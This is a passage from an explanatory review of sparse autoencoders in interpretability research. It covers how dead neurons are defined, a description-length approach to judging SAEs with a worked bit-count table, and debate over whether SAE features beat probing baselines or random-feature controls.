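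The definition of "dead" also matters. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model, 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time, so the average neuron is active on just under 0.1% of tokens. The average neuron would therefore count as dead by Roy and colleagues' standard, although the model's neurons got high interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues used a cut-off of one in a million and counted 3.5% of neurons as dead. They had regularly reset inactive neurons during training. Roy and colleagues also tried revival methods, with less success, but they tested only small image networks.

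### Replacing sparsity with description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose judging SAEs by how concisely they describe activations. Like the physicists who compare interpretability to description length, they want to measure the length of the whole description, not just the number of terms in it.

A simple code shows how this changes the trade-off. To describe an activation, a sender names each active feature and gives its strength. Naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, and suppose that each strength takes 8 bits. The table compares three invented SAEs that reconstruct equally well:

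| Dictionary size | Active features | Bits for each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 2,000 |
| 65,536 | 90 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 2,160 |
| 65,536 | 80 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 1,920 |

The SAE with 90 active features is sparser than the one with 100, but its description is longer because identifying each active feature in its larger dictionary takes more bits. Enlarging the dictionary shortens the description only if it reduces the number of active features from 100 to 83 or fewer.

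Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their approach on images of handwritten digits. Features for substantial pen strokes gave shorter descriptions than features for memorised whole digits or tiny fragments. A person would probably choose strokes too, so the measure matches human judgement in this case.

The details of the code affect which SAE scores best. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit to each name, so the simple code above barely penalises memorisation unless the bits needed to send the dictionary are also counted. The simple code would also favour absorption, since describing "short" with one feature takes half as many bits as with two. A better code could use the fact that "short" implies "starts with S" to send the general feature with no extra bits, which would remove absorption's advantage.

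Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object on practical grounds that description lengths can be compared fairly only between SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. Changing the number of active features in a dictionary of fixed size changes how well the SAE reconstructs, so they conclude that the method can't find the right number of active features for a given dictionary.

### The case for sparse features

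Sparse features can have all these failures and still be better than the alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recognise a known concept, such as a profession, from only a few numbers. Using raw activation channels from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the classifier was right 65% of the time, and it did significantly better with every SAE they tested. Barez and colleagues also report that many SAE features have a clearer single meaning than neurons do, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

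However, individual raw channels are a fairly weak baseline. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the main pathway between a transformer's layers gives individual channels a special role, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to match a concept. Classifiers that use all the channels and learn from labelled examples are a much stronger baseline. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which these classifiers outperformed ones built on SAE features, even when labels were scarce or unreliable.

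A defender of SAEs can answer that a classifier trained on labelled examples finds only what someone already knew to look for, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration and to prefer labelled classifiers for detecting known dangers.

Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that used random features, and the random versions did equally well on automated interpretability, recognising concepts and editing the model's behaviour. If that result holds up, these tests can't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, even when its features score far better than neurons.
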